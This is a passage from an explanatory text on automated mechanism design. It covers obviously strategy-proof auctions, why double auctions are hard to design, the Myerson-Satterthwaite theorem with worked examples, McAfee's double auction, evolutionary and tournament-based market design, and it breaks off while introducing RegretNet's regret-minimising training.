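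An auction with a rising price passes this test, even though it gives the same winner and essentially the same price as the sealed-bid auction. While the price is below 70, quitting gives Ana nothing, and staying can't give her less because she can quit later. Once the price reaches 70, staying can't earn her anything. In Li's laboratory experiments, people made fewer mistakes in the rising-price auction than in the sealed-bid one.

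The standard therefore depends on the procedure as well as on the table of outcomes and payments. A rising-price auction stops meeting the standard when it is converted into a one-shot truthful mechanism, as the revelation principle allows. To enforce the standard, an optimizer would have to choose the order of the questions as well as the table.

Sometimes asking people in the right order is enough. Suppose the designer of the bridge mechanism asks Ana first. If her value is high and she says so, she gains 6 whatever Ben does. If she claims a low value instead, she gets at best a two-thirds chance of the bridge at a low price, which is also worth 6 on average. Honesty passes the test if she judges the lottery by its average, but not if she judges it by its best outcome. If Ben is asked at all, he knows exactly what each answer will give him.

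Restricting the search to obviously strategy-proof mechanisms loses little for auctions of a single item. Li showed that obviously strategy-proof auctions are essentially those with a moving price, and the price can start at a reserve. Other good mechanisms, such as the median rule for the office temperature, cannot be run in an obviously strategy-proof way. Whatever the procedure, one of the three colleagues must be the first to face a real choice. If the other two share an ideal, that ideal is the median, whatever the first colleague does. Honesty could therefore lead to the temperature the first colleague likes least, and a lie could lead to their favourite. Letting one colleague choose any temperature from 19 to 21 degrees is obviously strategy-proof, but it ignores what the other two want.

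## Why double auctions are hard for the method

Most of the mechanisms so far have a single seller or organizer. In a *double auction*, several buyers and several sellers submit offers for the same kind of good. A buyer's offer is a *bid* and a seller's is an *ask*. Exchanges for stocks, currencies and commodities work this way. People often claim that automated mechanism design doesn't extend to such markets.

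### Clearing houses and continuous trading

Suppose four buyers value an item at 90, 70, 50 and 40, and four sellers, each with one to sell, value it at 10, 30, 46 and 72. For now, everyone makes honest offers.

A *clearing house* collects offers for a while and then matches them all at once. It pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on, as long as the bid is higher than the ask. Here three pairs trade and gain 80 + 40 + 4 = 124 in total, the most possible. Any single price between 46 and 50 would lead exactly these six people to trade.

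A *continuous double auction* makes a trade as soon as a bid meets an ask, so the result depends on who arrives when. The New York Stock Exchange and the Chicago Mercantile Exchange use variants of it. Suppose the buyer at 40 trades with the seller at 10, then the buyer at 50 with the seller at 30, the buyer at 70 with the seller at 46, and the buyer at 90 with the seller at 72. Together they gain only 30 + 20 + 24 + 18 = 92. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (Niu and Parsons, 2018) explains that continuous trading handles many transactions quickly but lets in people whom a clearing house would leave out. In this example, those are the buyer at 40 and the seller at 72.

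Both kinds of market need a rule for the price. Under the *k-pricing rule*, a matched pair trades at

$$p = k\cdot\text{bid} + (1-k)\cdot\text{ask},$$

where the designer picks $k$ between 0 and 1. With $k = 1/2$, the pair splits the difference. (Some papers attach $k$ to the ask instead, so their $k = 1$ is the $k = 0$ used here.) A clearing house can also charge everyone the same price, by applying the formula to the highest and lowest prices that clear the market, here 50 and 46.

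With $k = 1$ that common price is 50, and the third buyer's own bid sets it. He could bid 47 instead, still trade, and pay 47. No seller who trades can move this price, so sellers do best by reporting honestly. With $k = 0$ a seller's ask sets the price, so honesty is best for buyers but not always for sellers. When $k$ is between 0 and 1, both sides have a reason to misreport.

### The origin of the claim

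The claim that double auctions are hard for the method seems to come from Phelps and colleagues, who contrast the guarantees of Conitzer and Sandholm's method with their own work on much more complex markets. They say that designing a whole double auction is computationally infeasible for their own approach too, so they adjust parts of an existing one. They don't argue that Conitzer and Sandholm's method can't be extended. Niu and colleagues go further, describing double auctions as too complex to analyse theoretically, at least in the interesting cases.

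Double auctions are hard for the method for several reasons, some much more serious than others. The goals of a double auction conflict with each other, a realistic market has too many type profiles, and traders in a continuous market don't report just once. Traders also come and go, and an exchange can't replace all its rules at once.

### The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

A market designer would like trade to be efficient, truthful, voluntary and free of subsidies. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this is generally impossible even with one buyer, one seller and one item. The theorem has three conditions:

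- The two people's values are independent, and neither person knows the other's.
- Each value can fall anywhere in an interval, with positive probability density throughout, and the two intervals overlap.
- Both people have quasilinear utility.

Under these conditions, no mechanism can be truthful in Bayes-Nash equilibrium, individually rational ex interim and free of outside subsidy, and also transfer the item exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does.

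Myerson and Satterthwaite also calculated the smallest subsidy that would make efficient trade possible. Let $F_S(t)$ be the probability that the seller's value is below $t$, and $F_B(t)$ the same for the buyer. The subsidy is

$$\int \bigl(1-F_B(t)\bigr)\,F_S(t)\,dt,$$

where $t$ runs from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest. If both values are uniform between 0 and 1, this comes to 1/6, which is also the average gain from efficient trade. The subsidy would therefore cost as much as the trade is worth.

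The theorem depends on each of its conditions, but people often quote it without them. In *Evolutionary Mechanism Design*, for example, Phelps and colleagues present it as showing that no double-sided auction can be efficient, budget-balanced and individually rational. If the two values are correlated, a designer can sometimes use the correlation to make efficient trade possible, much as Crémer and McLean's seller did. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* drops the assumption of quasilinear utility and finds mechanisms that achieve efficiency by setting the probability that each person ends up with the item. In that setting, efficiency requires a lottery when the two values are nearly equal.

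The condition on densities matters most here because automated mechanism design works with lists of separate types. Myerson and Satterthwaite themselves give a counterexample with such types. The seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, all equally likely. Trade is worthwhile only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3. The example is easy because a single fixed price, 2, produces trade in exactly that case.

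### One buyer and one seller with two types each

A slightly harder example shows when the impossibility returns. The buyer values the item at 1 or $d+1$, and the seller at 0 or $d$, with $d$ greater than 1. All four combinations are equally likely. Trade is worthwhile in three of them, gaining $d+1$ when the buyer's value is high and the seller's is low, and 1 when both are high or both are low.

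Suppose trade takes place in all three cases. A buyer who reports the low value gets the item half the time and will pay at most 1/2 on average. A high buyer who claimed to be low would therefore gain at least $(d+1)/2 - 1/2 = d/2$, so an honest high buyer must gain at least as much. Similarly, a high seller sells half the time and must receive at least $d/2$ on average. A low seller could get this by claiming to be high, so an honest low seller must also gain at least $d/2$.

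Half of all buyers are high and half of all sellers are low, so honesty costs $d/4 + d/4 = d/2$ on average. Trade produces an average gain of $(d+1+1+1)/4 = (d+3)/4$. The gain covers the cost only if

$$\frac{d+3}{4} \ge \frac d2, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad d \le 3.$$

When $d$ is at most 3, suitable prices do exist. The pair trades at $d$ if both values are high, at 1 if both are low, and halfway between these prices if the buyer is high and the seller low. An honest high buyer then gains $(d+3)/4$ on average, compared with $d/2$ from lying, and a low seller faces the same two figures. (If $d$ is 1 or less, any fixed price from $d$ to 1 works.)

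At $d = 4$ the same prices would give an honest high buyer 1.75 and a liar 2. Lying pays because a buyer who claims to be low can still buy at 1, so the designer has to make that trade less certain. Let both of the trades that gain only 1 go ahead with probability $x$. An honest high buyer gains $1.25 + x/2$ and a liar gains $2x$, so $x$ can be at most 5/6. The resulting mechanism is:

| Buyer's value | Seller's value | Gain from trade | Chance of trade | Price |
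|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 5/6 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | −3 | 0 | – |

Its expected gain is $(5 + 5/6 + 5/6)/4 = 5/3$, or about 1.667. To check that nothing does better, let $a$ and $b$ be the chances of trade in the two cases that gain 1. The same calculation as before shows that honesty costs at least $a + b$ on average, while trade gains at most $(5 + a + b)/4$. The gain must cover the cost, so $a + b$ is at most 5/3 and the gain is at most $(5 + 5/3)/4 = 5/3$.

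| Requirements at $d = 4$ | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Types known | 1.75 |
| Bayes-Nash, ex interim individual rationality | 1.667 |
| Dominant strategies, ex post individual rationality | 1.5625 |
| Fixed price | 1.5 |

The dominant-strategy mechanism in the third row charges the buyer 4 whenever the buyer reports 5. If the buyer reports 1 and the seller reports 0, they trade at a price of 1 with probability 1/4. If that probability were any higher, a buyer who values the item at 5 would gain by reporting 1.

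This is the smallest possible two-sided market, and the method handles it easily because the linear program has only four probabilities of trade and four payments. The optimizer still works when $d$ is above 3, but the theorem means that the best achievable result is below the ideal. The optimizer calculates by how much. Othman and Sandholm used the method this way to measure how often the impossibility occurs for lists of discrete values.

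Like the other Bayes-Nash optima, this one can break with a small error in the assumed beliefs. A high buyer will lie if he thinks the seller is even slightly more likely to be low than high.

### Continuous values and larger markets

Myerson and Satterthwaite also found the best mechanism for values that are uniform between 0 and 1. It transfers the item only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. This captures 27/32 of the ideal gain, or about 84%.

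A simple market achieves the same result without honest reports. For this case, Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had found an equilibrium of the split-the-difference rule in which a buyer with value $v$ bids $\tfrac23 v + \tfrac1{12}$ and a seller with value $c$ asks $\tfrac23 c + \tfrac14$. A buyer who values the item at 1 bids 0.75, and a seller who values it at 0 asks 0.25. The bid is at least as high as the ask exactly when $v$ exceeds $c$ by 1/4 or more, so no procedure that both people join willingly can do better in equilibrium.

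The conflict between the goals weakens as a market grows. Take $n$ buyers and $n$ sellers, all with uniform values. Efficient trade moves the $n$ items to whichever $n$ of the $2n$ people value them most, which gains

$$\frac{n^2}{2(2n+1)}$$

on average. The smallest subsidy that makes this possible is $1/n$ of the gain. A single pair needs a subsidy as large as the gain itself, five pairs need a fifth of it, and a hundred pairs need 1%.

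Without a subsidy, the best mechanism for two pairs lets a matched pair trade only if their values are at least 0.184 apart, and captures 94% of the ideal gain. Gresik and Satterthwaite proved in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency* that the expected inefficiency of optimally designed mechanisms falls as the number of traders increases. Conflicting goals are therefore mainly a problem in small markets, where a linear program is most practical.

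### The number of type profiles

Five buyers and five sellers with ten possible values each have $10^{10}$ type profiles, far too many for a full table. But if all the buyers have the same prior and so do all the sellers, the designer can treat the traders on each side as interchangeable. When lotteries are allowed, the best mechanism under this restriction is as good as the best without it. If an optimal mechanism favours some buyers, averaging it over all relabellings of the buyers gives a mechanism that is equally good, and still truthful because the constraints are linear.

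A profile then only has to record how many traders on each side reported each value. Five buyers' reports can be distributed over ten values in 2,002 ways, and so can five sellers' reports, so there are $2{,}002^2$, or about 4 million, profiles.

The list of outcomes shrinks too. There are 252 ways to choose equal numbers of buyers and sellers to trade, but the program needs only each trader's chance of trading. If the buyers' chances have the same total as the sellers', some lottery over sets of trades produces them. With ten chances and ten payments per profile, the program has about 80 million unknowns and up to 360 million dominant-strategy constraints. That is very large, though perhaps not hopeless for the newer solvers. Ten traders on each side would again be out of reach, because there would be 8.5 billion profiles even after the reduction.

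Bayes-Nash truthfulness allows a much bigger shortcut. Myerson and Satterthwaite's solution replaces the two values with adjusted ones,

$$v - \alpha\,\frac{1-F_B(v)}{f_B(v)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad c + \alpha\,\frac{F_S(c)}{f_S(c)},$$

where $f_B$ and $f_S$ are the probability densities. The pair trades if the buyer's adjusted value is higher. With $\alpha = 0$ this is efficient trade, and a larger $\alpha$ blocks more of the trades that gain little. Under a regularity condition, the best mechanism uses the smallest $\alpha$ at which the market needs no subsidy. For one uniform pair, $\alpha$ is 1/3, which gives the minimum gap of 1/4.

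The same rule extends to many traders who each want to buy or sell one unit. The market ranks them all by adjusted value and matches them as a clearing house would. If values are independent and the designer trusts the prior, the size of the market is no obstacle, because the designer only has to find one number, however many type profiles there are.

The number of type profiles becomes a problem again if the designer insists on dominant strategies, or if people trade several different things. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) studies two people who negotiate over two assets. Even in this minimal extension of the classical problem, each person's type consists of three numbers. With ten possible values for each number, there are a million type profiles.

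### Continuous trading and its unknown equilibria

An electronic exchange can rarely collect everyone's valuations before it clears the market. Phelps and colleagues explain in *Evolutionary Mechanism Design* that the exchange can keep transactions flowing by trading continuously instead, but the mechanism is then no longer truthful.

Any equilibrium of a double auction has an equivalent truthful mechanism, but the designer can't write that mechanism down without knowing the equilibrium strategies, which researchers know only in special cases.

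Most of the results are for auctions in which everyone submits offers at once. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium for two traders in 1983. Steven Williams later showed that equilibria exist with many traders when $k = 1$, which is an easier case because sellers report their true values. Williams and Satterthwaite then extended this to other values of $k$. Matthew Jackson and Jeroen Swinkels proved that equilibria exist under a wide range of conditions, but they couldn't guarantee that people with higher values bid more. Philip Reny and Motty Perry could guarantee this when offers come in discrete steps, and Drew Fudenberg and colleagues could do so when the market is large.

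One can prove that an equilibrium exists without finding it, and there may be several. With uniform values and the split-the-difference rule, in another equilibrium everyone willing to trade at 1/2 offers exactly 1/2, while the other buyers bid 0 and the other sellers ask 1. This captures 75% of the ideal gain instead of 84%. In a third equilibrium, every buyer bids 0, every seller asks 1 and nobody trades. The same rules therefore have at least three truthful equivalents.

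In continuous trading, a trader must also decide when to make an offer, how to revise it and what to infer from everyone else's offers. A strategy is then a plan for every possible sequence of events, and no one has a general solution.

This is a strong objection to using the method to reproduce or improve an existing continuous market. It matters less for designing a new market, because the optimizer doesn't need to know how people behave under the old rules. The revelation principle also gives a limit on what the old market can achieve. Two buyers and two sellers with uniform values can't capture more than 94% of the ideal gain without a subsidy, however they haggle, if they play an equilibrium and take part willingly. The limit doesn't apply out of equilibrium, and human traders in laboratory experiments have often come very close to full efficiency.

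### Traders who come and go

In a real market, traders also differ in when they arrive and how long they can wait. The designer can include both in the type. A trading day with ten periods allows 55 combinations of arrival and departure. With ten possible values, each trader has 550 possible types, so two traders have 302,500 type profiles and four have about 90 billion.

The market's decisions also can't depend on information that hasn't arrived yet. If two type profiles are identical up to noon, the market must make the same decisions, or draw from the same lottery, for both until then. These requirements are linear equations, so a linear program can express a market that runs in separate periods. The obstacles are again the program's size and also the need for a prior over arrivals as well as values. Waiting doesn't remove the Myerson-Satterthwaite problem either. If a buyer and a seller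 bargain over time, they may eventually make every worthwhile trade, but the delay reduces their gains.

People have designed truthful markets of this kind by hand. One family of mechanisms applies a truthful one-period rule repeatedly and limits which traders may stay for the next period. A trader's dominant strategy is to report their value and how long they can wait as soon as they arrive.

Competition between markets causes a different problem, because the specification assumes that someone who stays out gets a known fallback, normally worth 0. In the simulated tournaments that Niu and colleagues use, every trader chooses a market each day, so the fallback is whatever a rival market offers. In the two-type example with $d = 3$, keeping people honest under efficient trade uses up the entire gain. If both people could expect to gain 0.1 elsewhere, the market would need a subsidy of 0.2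 to remain efficient. A designer can put a known rival's terms into the specification, but if the rival responds by changing its rules, neither market faces a fixed optimization problem.

Established exchanges also can't redesign their rules from scratch. Phelps and colleagues give the example of the London Stock Exchange, which is much older than game theory. They argue that such institutions can't realistically be expected to change their rules radically overnight, and that traders' habits also change gradually. This is a good reason to search a restricted family, such as the k-pricing rules, but the same difficulty applies equally to new designs worked out by hand.

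### Simple rules for one buyer and one seller

Where an optimizer is impractical, designers can use simple rules with known guarantees. The simplest is a fixed price at which the buyer and seller may trade. Truthfulness is a dominant strategy, and obviously so, because neither person can affect the price. When values are uniform on [0, 1], a price of 1/2 achieves 75% of the ideal gains from trade.

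Kathleen Hagerty and William Rogerson showed in 1987 that if values are continuous and the designer insists on dominant strategies, ex post individual rationality and payments that sum to zero, essentially the only options are fixed prices, which the designer may draw at random. The slightly better dominant-strategy mechanism in the two-type example works only because there are gaps between the possible values. For some distributions, even the best fixed price captures only a tiny share of the ideal gain.

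In another simple rule, the *random-offerer mechanism*, a coin toss decides who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A seller will ask for more than their true value and a buyer will offer less, so the rule isn't truthful, but the best offer is easy to calculate. With uniform values, a seller who values the item at $c$ asks $(1+c)/2$. The mechanism again captures 75% of the ideal gain, and in the two-type example with $d = 4$ it achieves 1.5, the same as a fixed price.

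Researchers proved in 2022 that the random offer always captures at least some constant share of the ideal gain when the two distributions are independent, a guarantee that a fixed price lacks. A later proof raised that share to about 32%. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets*, one of the AI-assisted results described earlier, proves that the best truthful mechanism captures at least half. These are worst-case bounds, and in the examples above the best mechanism captured 84% for uniform values and 95% for the two types.

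### McAfee's double auction

With several traders on each side, the best-known truthful rule comes from McAfee's *A dominant strategy double auction* (1992). Like a clearing house, it first counts the worthwhile trades, which numbered three in the example with four buyers and four sellers. It then averages the offers of the first pair that shouldn't trade, here the buyer at 40 and the seller at 72, which gives 56.

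If both traders in the last worthwhile pair would accept that price, all the worthwhile trades take place at it. Here the third buyer values the item at only 50 and would refuse, so the rule cancels the third trade and uses that pair's offers as prices for the other two. The first two buyers pay 50 each and the first two sellers receive 46 each. The traders gain 112 in total, the organizer keeps 8, and the cancelled trade would have added 4.

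The rule is truthful because no trader's own offer sets the price they trade at. The third buyer could get to trade by bidding 60, but all three pairs would then trade at 56, more than the item is worth to her. The mechanism needs no prior and no optimizer, and McAfee notes that the organizer can also run it orally with bid and ask prices.

McAfee's rule can sacrifice both efficiency and strict budget balance. McAfee attributes the inefficiency to the least valuable profitable trade, which the rule may prohibit. The organizer may also be left with money, so payments don't always sum to zero, but the rule never needs a subsidy and is therefore budget-balanced in the ordinary sense. Accounts of what the rule gives up can seem to contradict each other. In *Auctions, evolution, and multi-agent learning*, Phelps and colleagues say that it sacrifices efficiency, whereas *Evolutionary Mechanism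 Design* says that it sacrifices budget balance.

The loss of efficiency is small in a large market. If there are $m$ worthwhile trades, the rule cancels the least valuable one, which accounts for at most $1/m$ of the total gain. The money left with the organizer can be a bigger problem for the traders. Suppose three buyers value the item at 100, 98 and 1, and three sellers at 0, 2 and 300. The rule allows one trade, in which the buyer pays 98 and the seller receives 2, so the organizer keeps 96 of the 100 gained.

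Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016), in *SBBA*, designed a variant in which all the money stays with the traders. It sets a single price, the highest that clears the market. If the last buyer's bid determines that price, that buyer drops out, and so does one randomly chosen seller. In the example, the price is 98, and the first buyer trades with either the first or the second seller. The traders gain 99 on average instead of 4.

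The variant isn't always better for the traders. In the market with four buyers and four sellers, the price would be 50, and one of the three cheapest sellers, chosen at random, would drop out, possibly the one who values the item at only 10. The average gain would be about 103, compared with the 112 that traders keep under McAfee's original rule. Which rule is better for them therefore depends on the market, and a designer with a good prior could estimate this in advance.

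In *Neural Double Auction Mechanism* (2024), Suehara, Takeuchi and colleagues compared McAfee's rule with the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which is fully efficient but runs a deficit. They drew values uniformly between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.1 for the two smaller markets.

| Buyers and sellers | Gain under McAfee's rule | Gain under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Deficit under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | McAfee's share of the ideal gain |
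|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0.376 | 0.437 | 0.220 | 86% |
| 3 and 3 | 0.640 | 0.703 | 0.236 | 91% |
| 5 and 5 | 1.074 | 1.135 | 0.227 | 95% |

These figures set an upper limit on how much a computed mechanism could improve on McAfee's. With two traders on each side, even perfect efficiency would raise the gain by only 16%, and with five, by 6%. In markets like these, the full table becomes impractical at about the size where even an optimal mechanism could improve little on McAfee's.

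## Designing double auctions by simulation and learning

McAfee's rule suits a market that collects everyone's offers and clears once. For continuous trading, nobody knows the equilibria in general, so a designer can't calculate how people will behave under proposed rules. Researchers instead fill a simulated market with software traders, measure the result, change the rules and try again.

The usual measure is *efficiency*, the traders' total gain as a percentage of the largest possible gain. A real exchange can't calculate it because it doesn't know what the item is worth to each trader, but in a simulation the researchers choose those values. A measured efficiency of 95% is not a guarantee, because it applies to the traders in the simulation and others may behave differently.

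### Evolving traders and rules together

*Evolutionary search* keeps a population of candidate designs, discards those that score badly, and makes new ones by combining and randomly altering the rest. Dave Cliff of HP Labs applied it to markets in 2001. His search adjusted the numbers that controlled how software traders bid and one market setting, the probability that the next offer would come from a seller instead of a buyer. At a probability of 0 only buyers make offers, as in an ordinary auction with rising bids, and at 1 only sellers do.

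In *Co-evolutionary auction mechanism design*, Phelps, McBurney and colleagues independently tried the more ambitious task of evolving a pricing rule from scratch. They simulated a wholesale electricity market with three buyers and three sellers. Each trader had its own population of 100 small programs for choosing offers, and each program was scored by the profit it earned for its trader. Under a standard pricing rule, efficiency settled at about 74% over 10,000 generations. The researchers then added a population of 100 pricing rules, scored by the traders' total profit, and efficiency rose to about 95%.

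These figures make the method look better than it is, because in an earlier study of the same market, traders using a simple hand-written learning program also reached about 95% under the standard pricing rule. Evolving the pricing rule roughly made up for the poor trading that evolution had produced.

The traders' values were also the same in every game, so the programs could memorize them. If a buyer's value is always 20 and a seller's is always 10, a rule that sets the price at 15 works perfectly until the values change. Phelps and colleagues think this explains the high efficiencies. When they drew new values for each game and allowed only simple formulas, efficiency was around 86%.

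The evolved programs were crude. After 1,000 generations of the original experiment, each of the six traders repeated one of the two prices the market displayed, whatever the electricity was worth to it. In the later runs, a typical pricing rule set the price at the buyer's bid minus a constant. Phelps and colleagues suspect that more sophisticated traders would learn to exploit such a rule.

A system like this can also get stuck. Suppose the pricing rule ignores the offers and always sets a price of 50. Traders then have no reason to make meaningful offers, and they may all offer 0. A better pricing rule that uses the offers would then set a price of 0 and score badly, and a trader that started making sensible offers would gain nothing while the price is fixed. Neither population can improve unless both change at once. Phelps and colleagues found that when the search started from very bad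 pricing rules, it never recovered unless they added some reasonable rules by hand. They suggest that a similar trap may help to explain why most shops still have fixed prices, since an auction can't start without bidders and customers have nowhere to bid until one starts.

### Searching for a pricing rule

A real exchange announces its rules before traders respond, so Phelps and his colleagues stopped evolving the pricing rule and the traders' strategies at the same time. They gave all the traders the same learning strategy and searched only for the pricing rule. The strategy follows Alvin Roth and Ido Erev's model of how people learn in experiments. Under it, a trader chooses a price more often the more profit that price has earned.

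The first search varied only $k$, which sets where the price falls between the bid and the ask. The market had 30 buyers and 30 sellers. Half of a rule's score measured efficiency, and the other half measured how close each side's profit was to what it would earn if all trades were at the competitive price, where supply equals demand. The best value was $k = 0.5$, which puts the price midway between the bid and the ask. This result is plausible but not surprising, because the two sides were the same size and used the same strategy, and half the score rewarded balance between them.

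The researchers then allowed any arithmetic formula that combined the bid and the ask. After 90 generations the best formula was long and unreadable, but it set prices almost exactly halfway between the two offers, except when the ask was very small or equal to the bid. The search had rediscovered a rule already in wide use, much as Conitzer and Sandholm's optimizer rediscovered Myerson's auction, but in this case there was no proof that the rule was optimal.

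Simulation can be more informative where the standard theory doesn't apply. In a single-item auction, the seller earns the same on average whether the winner pays their own bid, the second-highest bid or a mixture of the two, if bidders are risk neutral and their values come from the same distribution. Andrew Byde used evolutionary search to study bidders who don't fit these assumptions. According to Phelps and colleagues, he found that a mixture is sometimes best, depending on the bidders' attitudes to risk and how much their values have in common.

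### When the traders change

Another experiment used two rules to try to make prices in a continuous double auction more stable. The first set each price at the average of the last four matched pairs of offers. The second rejected bids below a running estimate of the competitive price and asks above it. Phelps and colleagues report that these rules reduced price fluctuations with little or no loss of efficiency, and did no harm when the traders were more sophisticated.

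Niu and colleagues repeated the experiment with mixed results. When traders made random offers that never lost them money, the typical gap between the trading price and the competitive price fell from 13% to 4%, and efficiency rose slightly. But under the strictest version of the rules, efficiency was only 10% when traders used a strategy by Steven Gjerstad and John Dickhaut, which estimates from past offers how likely each price is to be accepted. The same traders reached 99.7% in an ordinary continuous double auction. Relaxing the rules restored efficiency but lost about half of the improvement in price stability.

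### Empirical game theory

The same rules can suit one kind of trader and fail with another, so a designer needs to predict which strategies traders will adopt. *Empirical game theory* does this by treating a few known trading strategies as the only ones available. William Walsh and colleagues developed the technique in 2002 to study bidding strategies. Phelps, Parsons and McBurney used it in *An evolutionary game-theoretic comparison of two double-auction market designs* to compare a clearing house with a continuous double auction.

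They considered three strategies: honesty, Roth and Erev's learning strategy, and a program that adjusts its profit margin to market conditions. For each of the 66 ways to divide ten traders among these strategies, they ran 2,000 simulated games with random values and recorded the average profit of each strategy. The result is a payoff table for a much smaller game, in which a trader's only decision is which strategy to use.

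The next step is to find the equilibria, where no trader would gain by switching strategy. There may be several, so the researchers estimated how likely each one is by assuming that traders gradually copy whatever earns more. If $m_j$ is the share of traders who use strategy $j$, it changes at the rate

$$\dot m_j = \bigl[u(e_j,m) - u(m,m)\bigr]\,m_j,$$

where $u(e_j,m)$ is the average profit of strategy $j$ when the population has the mixture $m$, and $u(m,m)$ is the average profit of all traders. A strategy spreads if it earns more than average and declines if it earns less. The researchers started from 1,000 random mixtures and counted how many led to each equilibrium.

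| Strategy everyone ends up using | Clearing house: probability | Clearing house: efficiency | Continuous: probability | Continuous: efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.38 | 100% | 0.05 | 86% |
| Learning | 0.11 | 99% | 0.70 | 97% |
| Automated program | 0.51 | 99% | 0.25 | 94% |

Weighting each efficiency by its probability gives 99% for the clearing house and 96% for the continuous auction. Honest traders do badly in continuous trading because the market matches them before better partners arrive. Dishonest offers partly correct this, and the copying process rarely leads to honesty in the continuous auction. Phelps and colleagues conclude that the lower efficiency of continuous trading is acceptable because it handles more transactions, and that the New York Stock Exchange probably lost little efficiency when it adopted continuous trading in the 1860s.

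These equilibria hold only among the strategies in the table, and an untested strategy might do better. Phelps and colleagues showed this danger in their later *Evolutionary Mechanism Design*, where they replaced the automated program with the forecasting strategy and with *sniping*, which waits for a favourable price or until the market is about to close. The learning strategy had looked the most likely winner in the continuous auction, but neither it nor honesty appeared in any equilibrium of the new comparison. The efficiency estimates hardly changed, however, so the method's ranking of the two markets was more reliable than its predictions of how people would trade in them. With 12 traders, the estimates were 100% for the clearing house and 97% for the continuous auction.

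Small errors in the payoffs can also change the prediction. In a clearing house with 12 traders who could choose honesty, learning or forecasting, 94% of random starting points led everyone to forecast. Phelps and colleagues then moved 2.5% of the payoffs from each of the other two strategies to the learning strategy. After this change, 61% of starting points led everyone to use the learning strategy. This suggested that a slightly better learning strategy could compete with forecasting, and an evolutionary search found one.

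The assumption that all starting points are equally likely is also questionable in an existing market. With six traders, a continuous auction has an equilibrium in which everyone snipes and efficiency is only 86%. Only 3% of random starting points led to it, but a market where most traders already snipe would probably end up there. Phelps and colleagues suggest using a clearing house in that situation. They also suggest publishing any strong new strategy found by the analysis, so that traders can adopt it and make the predicted equilibrium more likely.

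### Grey-box search

Analysing one market with ten traders took about a day on a computer of the time, far too slow for comparing many sets of rules. Niu and colleagues used a test that needed less computation and searched a much larger range of markets. They call their method *grey-box* because it judges markets purely by their results, as if they were black boxes, but uses those results to score the rules inside them.

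The possible markets form a tree with a branch for each type of rule:

- **Matching:** which bids to pair with which asks
- **Quotes:** which prices to display to traders
- **Acceptance:** which offers to allow
- **Clearing:** when to carry out trades
- **Pricing:** what matched traders pay and receive
- **Charges:** what fees the market collects

A market takes one option from each branch, and some options have their own parameters, such as $k$. The researchers fixed the charge at 10% of traders' profits, which still left more than 1.2 million combinations.

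They ran the test in the market design game of the Trading Agent Competition, in which several markets compete for the same traders. Each simulated day, every trader chooses a market based on its past profits in each. Markets score points for their share of the traders, their share of the fees, and the proportion of offers placed there that lead to trades.

The search repeated these steps 200 times:

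1. Build two new markets by choosing an option from each branch. Options with higher average scores are more likely to be chosen, but every option keeps some chance.
2. Enter them in a game with two of the best markets found so far and four standard ones. The standard markets are two clearing houses and two continuous auctions, with one of each charging 10% of profits and the other 100%.
3. Run the game for 500 days with 120 traders, half of them buyers. A quarter of the traders make random offers, and the others are divided equally between the learning strategy, the forecasting strategy and one that adjusts its profit margin.
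4. Use each market's score to update its own average and the average of every option it contains. Keep the ten best markets.

The search took about 16 hours. It built at most 400 new markets, or 0.03% of the possible ones, so it relied on an option's past scores to predict how well that option would perform in new combinations. It could easily miss two rules that are useful only together.

The researchers then entered three of the best markets in reruns of the 2007 and 2008 competitions, with 500 traders and the original hand-designed entries, and the new markets won both. A few of the old entries malfunctioned under the stronger competition and tried to charge invalid fees, but the new markets also beat the entries that worked properly. The table gives the new markets' scores against the 2007 entries and the efficiency of each when it ran alone with only one kind of trader.

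| Market | Tournament score | Efficiency with random traders | Efficiency with forecasting traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM7.1 | 199 | 99.3% | 58.5% |
| SM88.0 | 191 | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| SM127.1 | 180 | 98.0% | 99.5% |
| Best 2007 entry | 155 | – | – |
| Ordinary continuous auction | – | 97.5% | 99.7% |

All three new markets are compromises between a clearing house, which waits for everyone's offers before clearing, and a continuous auction, which clears after every new offer. They clear with a probability of 30% or 40% after each new offer.

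SM7.1 and SM127.1 also arrange as many trades as possible, even when fewer trades would produce a larger total gain. If everyone reported honestly in the earlier market with four buyers and four sellers, this rule would arrange four trades worth 92 instead of three worth 124. The tournament rewards markets whose offers lead to trades but doesn't measure efficiency, so this rule's success is unsurprising.

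The tournament winner, SM7.1, performed badly when all the traders used the forecasting strategy. Its efficiency had a standard deviation of 48 percentage points across runs, so it must have worked well in some and produced hardly any trades in others. One possible cause is its acceptance rule, which rejects any offer with less than a 40% estimated chance of finding a match. The problem didn't show up in the tournament because only a quarter of the traders there used that strategy.

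### Regret and RegretNet

A designer can train a neural network to act as a truthful or nearly truthful mechanism. The network turns participants' reports into outcomes and payments, and training penalizes *regret*, the amount a participant could gain by lying.

Suppose Ana values a painting at 70, Ben values it at 50, and the winner pays their own bid. If both bid their true values, Ana wins but gains nothing. She could have gained almost 20 by bidding just above 50, so her regret is 20. Ben's is 0, because he could win only by paying more than the painting is worth to him. If both values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, each bidder's regret averages about 16.7, whereas in Vickrey's auction it is always 0.

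With $U_i$ as the payoff defined for the linear program, participant $i$'s expected regret is

$$\mathrm{rgt}_i = \mathbb{E}_\theta\Bigl[\max_{\hat\theta_i} U_i(\hat\theta_i;\theta_i,\theta_{-i}) - U_i(\theta_i;\theta_i,\theta_{-i})\Bigr].$$

RegretNet, the network from *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, maximizes the seller's expected revenue subject to $\mathrm{rgt}_i = 0$ for every bidder. Since training can't impose this condition exactly, it minimizes

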